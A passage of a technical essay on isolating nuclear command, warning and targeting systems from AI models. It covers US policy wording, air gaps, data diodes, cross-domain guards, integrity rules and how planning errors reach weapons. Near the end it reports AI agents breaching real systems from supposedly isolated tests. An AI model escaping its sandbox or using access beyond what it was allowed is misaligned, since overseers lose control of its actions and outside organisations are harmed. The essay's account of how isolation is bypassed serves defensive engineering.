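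### Whether official policy reaches advisory AI

The broadest American wording is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the path from the order to the weapon. "Informing" appears to include warning and decision support, because they tell the President about the attack and the options. Vaddi says that the sentence is in a paragraph on unintended escalation, which supports this wider reading, since a false warning is one of the best-known ways such escalation could happen.

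The wording still leaves much open to interpretation. Lin considers it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning information. Officials could argue that a tool is helpful but not "critical". An officer who approved the merged picture without seeing the data from each sensor would count as a human in the loop. The wording may also be less deliberate than it looks. McGuire recalls proposing a statement on AI and nuclear decisions in 2021, when Pentagon officials found the idea strange, and says it "slipped into the review" almost because they had larger concerns.

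Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 working paper that also used the words "informing and executing". Saltini notes that similar language appeared in the non-binding Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on responsible military AI, and in the original February 2023 version of an American political declaration on the subject. The revised declaration of November 2023 left it out.

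Congress chose narrower wording that omits "informing". The defence act for fiscal year 2025, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions three ways this could happen: through the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The clause on validation would cover a learned model that checked whether a launch order was genuine, but a false warning that led to a properly validated order would not clearly breach any of the three clauses.

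The same section describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. The Federation of American Scientists objects that AI raises problems that keeping a human in the decision does not solve. The following year's act does not seem to have changed the legal position, since the Federation's overview of its main nuclear provisions, *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lists none on AI.

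The American and Chinese statement of November 2024 is narrower still, because it concerns only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi says American officials worked for a couple of years to obtain it. He describes it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, rather than an agreement. Russia has made no similar statement, according to Saltini, although Russian experts generally think that human judgement should remain central.

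In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications, a subject that includes advisory tools. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions do not bind states. A December 2024 resolution dealt with military AI in general.

| Text | What it covers | Does it reach advisory AI? |
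|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions | Probably, but a human in the loop is enough |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing national decisions | Probably, with the same weakness |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons | Not clearly |
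| US defence act for 2025 | Weapon functions, validation of orders, and human action in carrying them out | Not clearly |
| US-China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Yes, but it is not binding |
| Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | No |

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its 2027 draft in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This prohibition is firmer than the 2025 act's statement of policy, but it would allow a model to assess the attack and recommend the response. The draft would also set up a repository of AI failures and near misses.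 If the repository covered warning systems, it could supply some of the evidence that graders need.

Other proposals in Congress come closer to covering advisory AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, which the committee's draft does not. The bill would also require senior Pentagon approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is narrower on nuclear weapons, barring AI from authorising a launch. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but it is not specifically about nuclear weapons.

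Congress had not settled the final text by mid-November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass it in the short time before control of both changed hands.

The 2022 wording may not last either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* mentions a nuclear policy review that could bring changes. By law, the president must report on the nuclear employment strategy 60 days before implementing any changes that follow a posture review. The House committee wants the same report after any evaluation "similar" to a full review. An engineer who relies on the word "informing" to bring a warning tool under human control should therefore check that the wording is still government policy.

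## Isolating the networks with air gaps, data diodes and guards

Once a function is classified as surety-critical, engineers still have to keep AI systems on other machines from reaching it. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 requires an architecture that isolates surety-critical functions from all other functions. Partitioning separates programs that share one computer. Between computers, designers usually leave out the connection (an air gap), install a link that carries data in only one direction (a data diode), or inspect whatever passes between them (a cross-domain guard). All three methods are better at stopping intruders than at stopping wrong information.

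### Air gaps

An air-gapped system has no network link to anything outside it, so an AI model elsewhere cannot query it or send it a command, and an intruder on the internet cannot connect to it. However, its operators still have to load new software, copy out fault logs and replace worn parts, and each of these jobs moves data or hardware across the gap.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors, says in its draft cyber security guide for power plants that removable media and diagnostic equipment are ways into a standalone system. It also warns that many off-the-shelf parts support communications, so a technician who fits one may accidentally break the air gap. The NRC therefore expects operators to protect a standalone system as diligently as a connected one.

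Attackers have crossed air gaps. In 2008 malware got into the Pentagon's classified networks, and by 2010 other malware had reached the control equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection.

Manual 91-119 requires developers to protect critical software with encryption, digital signatures or similar methods when they send it over a link outside the weapon system's control. If they move it on a rewritable drive, the protection must be able to reveal tampering. If they use a write-once disc, it must be new, recorded in a single session and closed against further writing. They then compare the disc bit for bit with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote it, so that a corrupted writing program isn't used to check its own output.

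These checks can show that software wasn't changed between sender and recipient, but not that it was sound when it was sent. If an adversary had corrupted the training data of a learned component, the resulting parameters would cross the gap with a valid signature. An air gap also doesn't stop an officer from reading a recommendation on one side and typing it into a computer on the other.

### Data diodes

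In most data diodes, a laser on the sending side turns data into pulses of light, and a detector on the receiving side turns the pulses back into data. Story and den Besten (2026) built one from about $70 of ordinary network parts in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*. They took two copper-to-fibre converters and ran an optical fibre from the first converter's transmit port to the second one's receive port. They left the second converter's transmit port unconnected and covered it with tape.

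Ordinary network equipment does not send until it detects a signal coming back. The builders therefore added an optical splitter, which returns part of the sender's own light to its receive port. The sender then detects a working link, although no light from the receiver reaches it.

A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but its rules are in software, so an intruder who takes it over can rewrite them. A data diode has no hardware for a return path, so nobody can reverse it remotely.

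A data diode guarantees one-way flow only on its own link. In their laboratory, Story and den Besten also joined the two computers with an ordinary two-way cable so that the sender could control the receiver during tests, and both machines were connected to the campus network. This was sensible for an experiment, but in a weapons facility the same cable would let data bypass the diode, and a reviewer who examined only the diode would miss the problem.

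A diode's direction also determines what it protects. A diode pointing into a critical system stops secrets from leaving by that route, but it lets in malicious software and bad advice. An attacker can damage the system this way without receiving any data from it.

### Sending without a receipt

In an ordinary file transfer, the receiver signals which packets of data are missing, and the sender transmits them again. A diode cannot carry that reply, so the sender has to transmit enough extra data in advance to make up for losses. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes on industrial networks, lists two common methods. One is an error-correcting code, which adds calculated packets that let the receiver rebuild a limited number of lost ones. The other is to send everything several times.

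Suppose each packet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost. If the sender transmits three copies and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

Sending one copy of a 10,000-packet file would lose about ten packets on average, while sending three copies would leave about a 1 in 100,000 chance that any packet is missing.

The losses are often not independent, though. Story and den Besten found that packets tend to be lost in clusters, and that 99.99 per cent of their losses happened because the receiving program was too slow. By default, Linux buffers about 213 kilobytes of incoming data for the program, and a gigabit link can fill that buffer in less than 2 milliseconds. If the program pauses for longer, it loses everything that arrives until it catches up.

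Suppose losses still average 1 in 1,000 but come in runs of 50 packets, and the sender transmits the three copies of each packet one after another. Most packets caught in a run lose all three copies. The chance of losing a packet altogether is then about 1 in 1,040, hardly lower than if it were sent once. Sending the whole file three times in succession spreads the copies out, so a single run usually wipes out only one copy of a packet. This still fails if the receiver is switched off or falls behind at the same point in every pass.

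Reliability also depends on the software. Story and den Besten found that only 93.89 per cent of their transfers succeeded with netcat, a common tool that has no protection against loss. They found reliable settings for two other programs and wrote one of their own.

*Lightweight FEC* (2019) points out that a strictly one-way channel cannot guarantee error-free transmission, and proposes letting the receiver send back only the minimum needed to request a repair. This would be a poor choice when a critical system sends its status to an AI model. A request that names one packet out of 1,024 would carry 10 bits into the critical system, and the machine running the model would choose them. Manual 91-119's conditions for continuously delivered software already rule out such requests.

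Losing a status report usually does little harm, because another will follow. Losing an order is far more serious, so diodes are better suited to data leaving a critical system than to orders entering it. A command post that sent orders through a diode would need a separate path for confirmations, which a reviewer would also have to assess.

### Guards

Some data has to enter the protected side or pass both ways, and for this engineers use a guard. The Pentagon's broader term is "cross-domain solution", which Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, applies to controlled interfaces between networks with different security markings. The term also covers systems that let a person view another network without moving files between the two. A guard that transfers data typically works in stages:

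1. A protocol break ends the sender's connection at the guard, which extracts the content and starts a new connection on the far side. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a manufacturer's guide, describes doing this across a data diode.
2. A format check confirms that every field has the right type and length and a permitted value.
3. A content filter looks for malicious or forbidden material. It takes complex files apart, so that it can inspect a picture inside a document inside an archive. AFRL (2021), the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists this ability for its X-ARBITOR guard, which can control flows between as many as 22 domains.
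4. A person may review the result. The online encyclopedia article *Cross-domain solution* mentions audited human review only for transfers from a more secret network to a less secret one.

Suppose a learned program sends a track report to a warning centre. The report has an identification number, a position, a speed, an object type and a confidence score. It mislabels a civilian space launch as a missile, with a confidence of 0.97. Every field has a permitted value, the signature is valid and the message contains no hidden file, so the guard passes it. To detect the error, the guard would need its own sensors and its own means of interpreting their data, which would make it a second warning system.

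A human reviewer at the guard would probably not help either. Such reviewers look for secrets rather than false information, and they usually check files leaving the secret network, while the false report is entering it.

Designers can limit the harm in some cases by restricting the content of messages. A guard could pass messages from a maintenance model that flag a part for inspection and block any that declare a part sound. A false message would lead only to an unnecessary inspection, provided technicians didn't take the absence of a message to mean that a part was sound. This approach does not work for early warning, because a single bit indicating attack or no attack is enough to mislead a president.

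Guards also need more upkeep than diodes. Adam says they are high-value targets that need regular patches for as long as the weapon system is in service, and that a new one takes two to five years or more to build. In the path of a Critical Signal, those patches would conflict with the Air Force's rule that it may field only the certified configuration. Adam says that for many weapon systems, building the guard into a programmable chip can cut long-term costs substantially. Manual 91-119 counts the logic on such a chip as software, so it would still need verification. A guard that used a trained model as its content filter would put a learned component in the path it was supposed to protect.

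The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the American programme for these devices. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* states that the office of that name maintains the security requirements and oversees testing. According to Adam, the Pentagon may deploy only devices on the office's approved list, and the office updates its requirements, known as Raise the Bar, every year. The NSA keeps the requirements on restricted government sites. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* states that all data sent to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross a hardware-enforced one-way link. Owl sells such links, so a reviewer should confirm the requirement with the NSA.

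A contractor could truthfully describe a system as protected by data diodes even if data flows both ways. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains in its security manual that a diode requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. A two-way guard can therefore contain two diodes that point in opposite directions. A reviewer needs to know how many diodes a system has and which way each one points.

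### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

The direction in which data should flow depends on what the designer is trying to protect. The Bell-LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s, protects secrecy. A program may not read data above its own secrecy level or write data to a lower level, so information can only stay at its level or move to a more secret one.

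The Biba model, which Kenneth Biba published in 1977, protects integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data and programs. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself, and it may not write to anything more trustworthy. Information can only stay at its level or move down, towards less trusted systems. If S is a system's secrecy level and I its integrity level, data may flow from system A to system B when

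- S(A) ≤ S(B), under Bell-LaPadula;
- I(A) ≥ I(B), under Biba.

Military networks mostly follow the secrecy rule. Story and den Besten give the example of a diode that lets data flow only from a less classified network to a more classified one. Advice from an AI model would enter a nuclear network in the same direction. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder, NORAD's system for combining sensor data, draws on commercial, military and government sensors, whose data previously stayed in separate systems. The secrecy rule does not require keeping such data out.

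Protecting a critical function from an AI model requires information to flow in the opposite direction. The table applies both rules to a high-integrity critical system and a low-integrity model.

| Where the model runs | Data from the critical system to the model | Data from the model to the critical system |
|---|---|---|
| On a less secret network | Bell-LaPadula forbids it | Biba forbids it |
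| On an equally secret network | Both allow it | Biba forbids it |
| On a more secret network | Both allow it | Both forbid it |

In the first row, no flow satisfies both rules, so the designer needs an air gap. In the other two rows, a diode that points from the critical system to the model satisfies both. A model that monitors nuclear equipment for faults should therefore run on a network classified at least as highly as the equipment's own, with no path back to the equipment.

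A weapon system cannot work if it only sends data, because it must also receive orders, targeting data and new software. The Biba integrity model allows these inputs if they come from a source at least as trustworthy as the system itself, so the protection depends on how someone decided that the source qualified. If a planner signs a file that a machine learning model drafted, the file may enter as trusted human work even though nobody has checked its contents.

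### The civil reactor rules

The NRC's draft guidance for American power reactors follows the integrity rule. It describes an acceptable network as having five concentric levels, with the systems most important to safety and security in Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers that hardware enforce this, with a transmitter in the more secure level and a receiver in the less secure one. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, likewise describes critical systems as isolated by air gaps or hardware devices.

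The NRC's design is close to what a keep-out rule for AI would need, because an office computer could run a learned model on reactor data without having a network path to the safety system. However, the draft also allows lower-level equipment to start communications with critical equipment by exception, if the operator provides a full justification and a risk analysis. A reviewer who hears that a plant follows the design should therefore ask for the list of exceptions.

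The NRC does not accept a diode as sufficient on its own, because attackers can bypass it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless connections or physical access. The draft suggests checking that updates to equipment behind a diode contain no known malware and have not been altered in transit. Like the Air Force's rules on discs and drives, these checks could miss harmful parameters in a learned component, since such parameters need not resemble malware.

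Two parts of the NRC's approach would transfer well to nuclear weapons. First, inspectors start at the critical equipment and follow every cable outwards to its end, and they examine dependencies such as electrical power and cooling. Second, the operator can exclude a pathway from inspection only by demonstrating that no attack could use it. Equipment behind a diode or an air gap still counts as indirectly connected.

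The nuclear power industry also uses a weaker form of isolation. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes keeping unqualified monitoring data out of plant operations by writing operators' tasks so that none of them requires it. This is an administrative measure, the weakest kind in the Energy Department's ranking, and it relies on operators disregarding information they may already have seen.

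The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the final version of the guide in February. A separate guide covers plants licensed under the newer Part 53 rules, according to a timeline by Sandia National Laboratories (2026). The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026), issued in June, proposes revising the Part 53 guide but is not yet the agency's final position.

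Blocking all incoming data suits a reactor, which can shut down safely without outside instructions, but it would not work for missile and bomber crews, who have to receive orders.

### The nuclear command networks

Old equipment used to provide some isolation by accident. Until 2019, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries messages to the nuclear forces, used 8-inch floppy disks. Hays explains that many parts of American NC3 began as analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. He expects the change to make them faster, more resilient and easier to connect, but also to expose them to new or different attacks through computer networks and the supply chain.

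The NRC's draft treats an analogue link at a well-chosen point as a form of digital isolation. A voltage that represents a temperature may be wrong, but it can't deliver a program to the equipment that reads it. If engineers replace the analogue link with a network cable, they lose this isolation unless someone has recognised it and put another barrier in its place. A reviewer should therefore compare the new network with the old one, including the features that nobody designed for security.

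Modernisation also divides responsibility for each path. The commander of STRATCOM has led the NC3 enterprise, which has hundreds of interconnected components, since 2018, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain split among other organisations. Adam notes that a single guard may need approval from several officials, depending on the networks it joins. Each official could correctly judge their own network to be well isolated while a path existed across all the networks.

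Nuclear networks are under pressure to connect to more systems. Hays says that NC3 modernisation must fit with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's programme to link sensors and forces across the services and with allies. Adam argues that weapon systems in general often need cross-domain devices because they have to be interconnected. If nuclear networks follow that pattern, they will depend more on guards and less on air gaps.

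### AI models on classified networks

AI companies began offering their models for classified work before these questions had public answers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Neither announcement was about nuclear command and control.

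In March 2025 Gen. Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that making full use of AI would require advanced platforms "across multiple classifications" (quoted by Hays and by Mishra and Reiner). He also saw opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture", while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

A model on a classified network can analyse sensitive data without that data moving to a less secret network, and this arrangement permits a diode from the critical system to the model. But classification concerns secrecy and doesn't make the model's output more trustworthy. Cutting a network off from the internet also doesn't separate the programs inside it from one another.

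Moving a model to a more highly classified network could even remove a safeguard. Suppose the model runs on an unclassified network and nuclear planning software runs on a secret one. Anyone who wants to connect them must use an approved guard and complete the testing and authorisation it requires. If the model moves to the secret network, both programs may be in the same security domain. In Adam's comparison, guards connect domains at different levels and firewalls connect networks at the same level, so the cross-domain rules might no longer apply. There would then be less inspection between the model and the planning software.

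If the secret and top secret networks ran copies of the same model, an officer could not usefully check one network's results against the other's, because both copies would make the same mistakes.

Events in 2026 gave another reason to test isolation directly. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber security test had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents show that developers can be mistaken about whether their own systems are isolated, and that an AI agent may use an opening its developers did not know about. They happened in research environments, so they do not show that nuclear networks have the same faults. Engineers can partly check the isolation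 provided by an air gap or a diode by trying to send data in the forbidden direction on the installed equipment, and by repeating the attempt after any maintenance that could have added a connection.

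## Tracing war plans and targeting data into the weapon

However well engineers isolate a weapon, its target has to come from outside it. Staff choose the target, work out its coordinates and load them into the weapon. American planners have used computers for much of this work since the early 1960s. A faulty planning model could therefore send a weapon to the wrong place even if the model has no connection to the circuits that arm or launch it.

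### How planners built the early war plans

The first integrated American plan, SIOP-62 (SIOP stands for Single Integrated Operational Plan), took effect in April 1961 and combined the nuclear bombers and missiles of the separate services. More is public about its successor, SIOP-63, which was in force during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), which the government has released with deletions, describes how the staff built that plan in about eight months:

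1. They started from an inventory of some 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, and kept those of strategic significance in a database on computer tape.
2. They weighted each installation by its value to the plan's three tasks, which were to destroy nuclear forces, other military forces outside the big cities, and military and industrial targets inside them.
3. A computer grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and found the smallest number of aim points that would do the required damage.
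4. Planners matched bombers and missiles to the aim points. For each one they worked out a route past the enemy's defences and estimated the chance of getting through. If it was too low, they changed the route or tried another aircraft or missile.
5. They sent the details on machine-readable cards to the commands that owned the forces, which wrote full flight plans and returned them.
6. A computer resolved conflicts in arrival times, so that one weapon would not destroy another, and the staff prepared a strike timing sheet for every sortie.

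*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) suggests that the first plan was essentially a stack of these timing sheets. SIOP-63 offered five main attack options and as many as 4,000 courses of action, and the same aircraft could have a different target under each option. A president who picked an option also accepted thousands of earlier decisions he would never see individually. GAO's 1991 report for Congress, *Strategic Weapons*, describes a process that still aimed to give the president a range of prepared options.

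Many of the numbers behind the plan were estimates. One committee proposed assuming that 2.7 per cent of missile warheads would be duds. Small changes in such estimates can have large effects. Suppose planners need a 90 per cent chance of destroying a base, and each weapon independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Two weapons give 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent, so the planners have to assign three. If they raise the estimate for each weapon to 70 per cent, two are enough, because 1 − 0.3² = 91 per cent. Across 1,000 such targets, that change removes 1,000 weapons from the plan, while the target coordinates stay the same.

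Officers could at least see these assumptions and argue about them. The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the methods overestimated enemy forces' chance of success and underestimated that of American forces, which made the plan excessively destructive. If a learned model had supplied the estimates, the officers could still have objected to the result but would have struggled to find the assumption that produced it.

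Planners' estimates of fallout in friendly and neutral countries also omitted the fallout from enemy weapons exploding nearby, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Even from American weapons alone, the estimated dose at some places exceeded the limits the Joint Chiefs of Staff had set. The chiefs approved the plan anyway and asked the staff to keep trying to meet the limits.

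By the late 1970s, computers performed "virtually all of the calculations" in SIOP planning, according to Hopkins's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff*. One system maintained the database of installations, a second handled missile planning and a third assigned aircraft. Staff lost time carrying the output of one computer to the next and looked forward to a single system that would do everything without intermediate steps.

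The old arrangement gave people chances to notice mistakes. In 1962 a second organisation had to turn each card into a workable flight plan, and the planning staff then checked the result. The histories do not record how many errors these exchanges caught, but a designer who automates one of these exchanges should still find out whether anyone was relying on it as a check.

### Today's planning network

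US Strategic Command's planning system is the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* (Welsh, 2014) describes two subsystems, including the Mission Planning and Analysis System. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2012 that this subsystem was meant to provide planning for all American strategic nuclear forces and some conventional ones. ISPAN also maintains the war plans' target database, according to Nukestrat, a website on nuclear strategy.

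The network, ISPAN, already generates options as well as storing them. According to AFCEA's *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*, when a threat arises, ISPAN produces several courses of action, with estimates of success, collateral damage, resources and time, and commanders choose among them. A learned planning tool would therefore change how the computer generates these options.

Most public descriptions of ISPAN date from the 2010s, so the present software may be different. The U.S. Air Force budget request for 2018 included money to modernise the planning subsystem, but it does not show what software is in use now. Gen. Cotton did not name any tool in his 2024 remarks about AI-enabled decision support. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a more specific possible use, in which AI finds the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict. Lin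 adds that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

The table shows where learned components could enter the chain. All the uses are hypothetical.

| Stage | Possible use | An error that would look normal | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | Identifying buildings in satellite images | A real building with the wrong function | A source that does not depend on the images |
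| Aim points | Grouping neighbouring installations | A point that causes more damage to a nearby town than necessary | Recalculation from the original list and a population map |
| Weapon allocation | Estimating the chance of getting past defences | An estimate that is slightly too high | Test records and separate war games |
| Routes and timing | Choosing a cruise missile's path | A path that crosses a neutral country | A simple program that compares every path with a map |
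| Prepared options | Drafting or ranking the choices | A list that omits the least destructive choice | A second list that planners write without the model |

### What the manual protects and what it exempts

Under manual 91-119, Navigation Validation covers the targeting data inside the weapon system as well as the weapon's course, so the Department of the Air Force protects that data as a Critical Signal. Software that carries the data within the aircraft or missile should go through NSATE, the middle grade of verification. If an error or reset compromises the location of the target or the weapon, the software must invalidate the navigation information and inhibit arming.

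However, this protection begins only after mission planning. A note in the manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety design certification because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data". The planning software can therefore calculate a coordinate without certification, while the software that passes that coordinate along inside the aircraft needs independent verification.

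The exemption covers only aircraft. The manual's general scope includes software that processes data to "Target" a nuclear weapon, so planning software for land-based missiles seems to need certification. But the manual applies to weapon system software, and the Air Force could argue that a planning network at Strategic Command's headquarters is not part of any weapon system. A reviewer should get a written ruling on this from the Air Force's nuclear weapons safety branch.

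There are good reasons to exempt mission-planning software. It cannot prearm or release anything, and a crew must act before its output has any effect. As with early warning software, months of verification would also delay updates when targets and defences change.

The stated reason is weaker, because it depends on what "entering" involves. American units still planned missions from paper charts, estimates and photographs at the time of the 1986 strike on Libya, after which the Air Force pushed to automate the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A navigator who measures a position on a chart and types it in knows where the place is, but a crew member who loads a finished mission file may never look at the coordinates. The manual does not define "entering", so it is unclear whether loading a file counts.

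### When the operator copies a machine's output

Suppose a crew has orders to attack an airfield at latitude 48.25 degrees north, but the planning program gives the latitude as 48.35. The operator copies that number correctly, and the crew makes every required affirmation. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the weapon goes about 11 kilometres north of the airfield, to a place nobody meant to attack.

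The manual's definition of human intent is met, even though the operator meant to attack the airfield and not whatever is 11 kilometres to the north. The entry shows that an authorised person accepted the number. Unless that person had another way of knowing where the airfield was, it is not evidence that they chose the place.

Lin points out that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against some ground truth, such as an up-to-date chart or a coordinate from a separate source. An operator who has only a printout from the same planning program can check that the data was typed correctly, but not that the target is right. This would be so even if the operator had no tendency to defer to machines.

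The manual requires the weapon system to identify "improper or incorrect" entries and notify the operator. Software can easily reject a latitude of 95 degrees, which doesn't exist, but it can detect that a valid latitude such as 48.35 degrees is wrong only if it has a separate record of where the target should be.

### Why integrity checks pass a wrong coordinate

An integrity check detects changes to data by using a check value sent with it. In a very simple version, the sender removes the decimal point from the latitude, divides by 97, and sends the remainder as the check value. For 48.2500, the sender divides 482,500 by 97 and gets a remainder of 22. If a fault in transit changes the latitude to 48.3500, the receiver divides 483,500 by 97 and gets a remainder of 52. The remainders differ, so the receiver rejects the data.

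Now suppose the planning program itself produced the wrong value, 48.3500. The sender and receiver both calculate a check value of 52, so the data passes. Stronger methods, such as digital signatures, also miss errors that were in the data before it was sent.

Navigation Validation doesn't solve the problem either if the weapon can compare its position only with the wrong coordinate. The check would correctly confirm that the weapon was heading for latitude 48.35.

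Most other Critical Signals are easier to protect than coordinates. The manual requires their data patterns to differ from one another in as many bits as possible, so that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid signal into another. A designer can do this for a prearming command because there are few commands and many unused patterns. But nearly every pattern of digits in a set of coordinates represents a real place. Designers can add check bits to catch accidental changes, but no format can distinguish the wrong place from the right one if both are validly encoded.

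### The Belgrade embassy and Mount Erebus

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. CIA officers had its street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from building numbers on parallel streets.

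Reviewers then checked the site against military and intelligence databases. None of these had the embassy's correct location, although it had moved there in 1996. An intelligence officer who doubted the location raised his concerns with colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

If Tenet's account is right, the bombs hit the coordinates they had received, so protecting the data better on its way to the aircraft would have made no difference. More reviews would not have helped either if the reviewers had used the same databases.

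Air New Zealand flight 901, a DC-10 on a sightseeing flight over Antarctica, crashed on 28 November 1979 even though the coordinates involved were accurate. According to the airline, a member of its navigation staff had mistyped the longitude of the last waypoint the year before, as 164°48′ east instead of 166°48′. The mistake put the computer's route over the flat ice and water of McMurdo Sound, and the crew saw that route at their briefing.

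Hours before the flight, the navigation staff corrected the waypoint's longitude to 166°58′. They later said they thought this would move the waypoint about 4 kilometres, but the correction moved it about 50, and the new route passed over Mount Erebus. Nobody told the crew about the change, and they entered the new coordinates correctly into the aircraft's navigation system. They flew into the mountain's lower slopes in a whiteout, and all 257 people on board died.

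The official inquiries disagreed about the main cause. The chief inspector of air accidents blamed the captain's decision to continue at low level without being certain of the aircraft's position. Justice Peter Mahon, who led the royal commission, blamed the airline for changing the route without telling the crew. On either view, the crew meant to fly down the sound, and typing the coordinates did not show that they intended to fly the changed route.

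Neither case involved machine learning or nuclear weapons, but both are useful because people entered or approved the data and the equipment transferred it unchanged to the aircraft or the bomb.

### Ways to catch a wrong target

Independent recomputation means deriving the coordinates again from a different source and, if possible, by a different method. In Belgrade, a current list of embassy addresses or someone who knew the city might have exposed the error. Running the same planning program twice, or giving two programs the same database, would catch a calculation fault but not a wrong record.

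Recomputation, like the monitors in cars, works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The forces committed to SIOP-63 in August 1962 comprised 1,991 aircraft and missiles, or about 2 million possible pairs. Finding good arrival times for every weapon is hard, but a short, readable program can check each pair and report any two weapons that would arrive too close together. A learned model could then produce the schedule, and engineers would only have to certify the program that checked it.

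No program of that kind can determine whether a building is an arms agency or an embassy, so a target's identity has to be checked against separate evidence about the world.

A source label attached to each coordinate would record where it came from, how old it was and whether a model had produced it. A label stating that officers had estimated the Belgrade position from street numbers might have led a reviewer to ask for a more reliable position. A label is useful only if it stays with the coordinate, so the system should sign the two together and display both to the operator. The label is easily lost when someone copies a coordinate by hand. Labels also become less useful as models produce more of the coordinates, because people soon stop noticing a warning that appears on nearly every entry.

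Comparing each plan with the previous one takes little effort and would probably have prevented the Erebus crash. A program that flagged every waypoint that had moved more than 5 kilometres would have caught the 50-kilometre shift, though the airline would still have had to tell the crew. But the comparison misses errors carried over from the previous plan, such as the mistyped longitude once it had become the standard route. It also has no earlier value to check for a new target, such as the one in Belgrade. If planners rebuild the whole war plan, thousands of legitimate changes could make an important error hard to spot. The program should compare each value with an approved baseline as well as the last edition, because a series of small changes could otherwise add up to a large one without being flagged.

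### Making planning tools inherit a level

A stricter remedy is to give a planning tool the same level of scrutiny as the software it feeds. Software that carries targeting data inside an aircraft needs NSATE, so a program that generated the data would need at least NSATE too. This would fix the inconsistency of requiring more scrutiny for software that copies targeting data than for software that chooses it.

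Civil aviation has a similar rule for the tools developers use to build and test software. Under DO-178C, a tool needs formal qualification if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. The strictness of the qualification depends partly on the level of the aircraft software.

The main difficulty in nuclear planning is deciding how far back the weapon's level should pass. A mission-planning program takes its targets from a database, which takes them from analysts, who may use an image-recognition model. If all of these inherited the level, the Air Force would have to certify much of the intelligence system and could no longer correct an outdated target quickly. Inheritance should therefore stop at a check that uses independent evidence and could catch an error before the data reaches the weapon. The check and everything between it and the weapon would take the weapon's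 level.

The existing exemption could then remain in a narrower form. Mission-planning software would stay exempt if the operator or a certified program compared the software's coordinates with a source that the software had not supplied. If the operator only copied or loaded the output, the planning software would need the same grade of verification as the software that carries its data.

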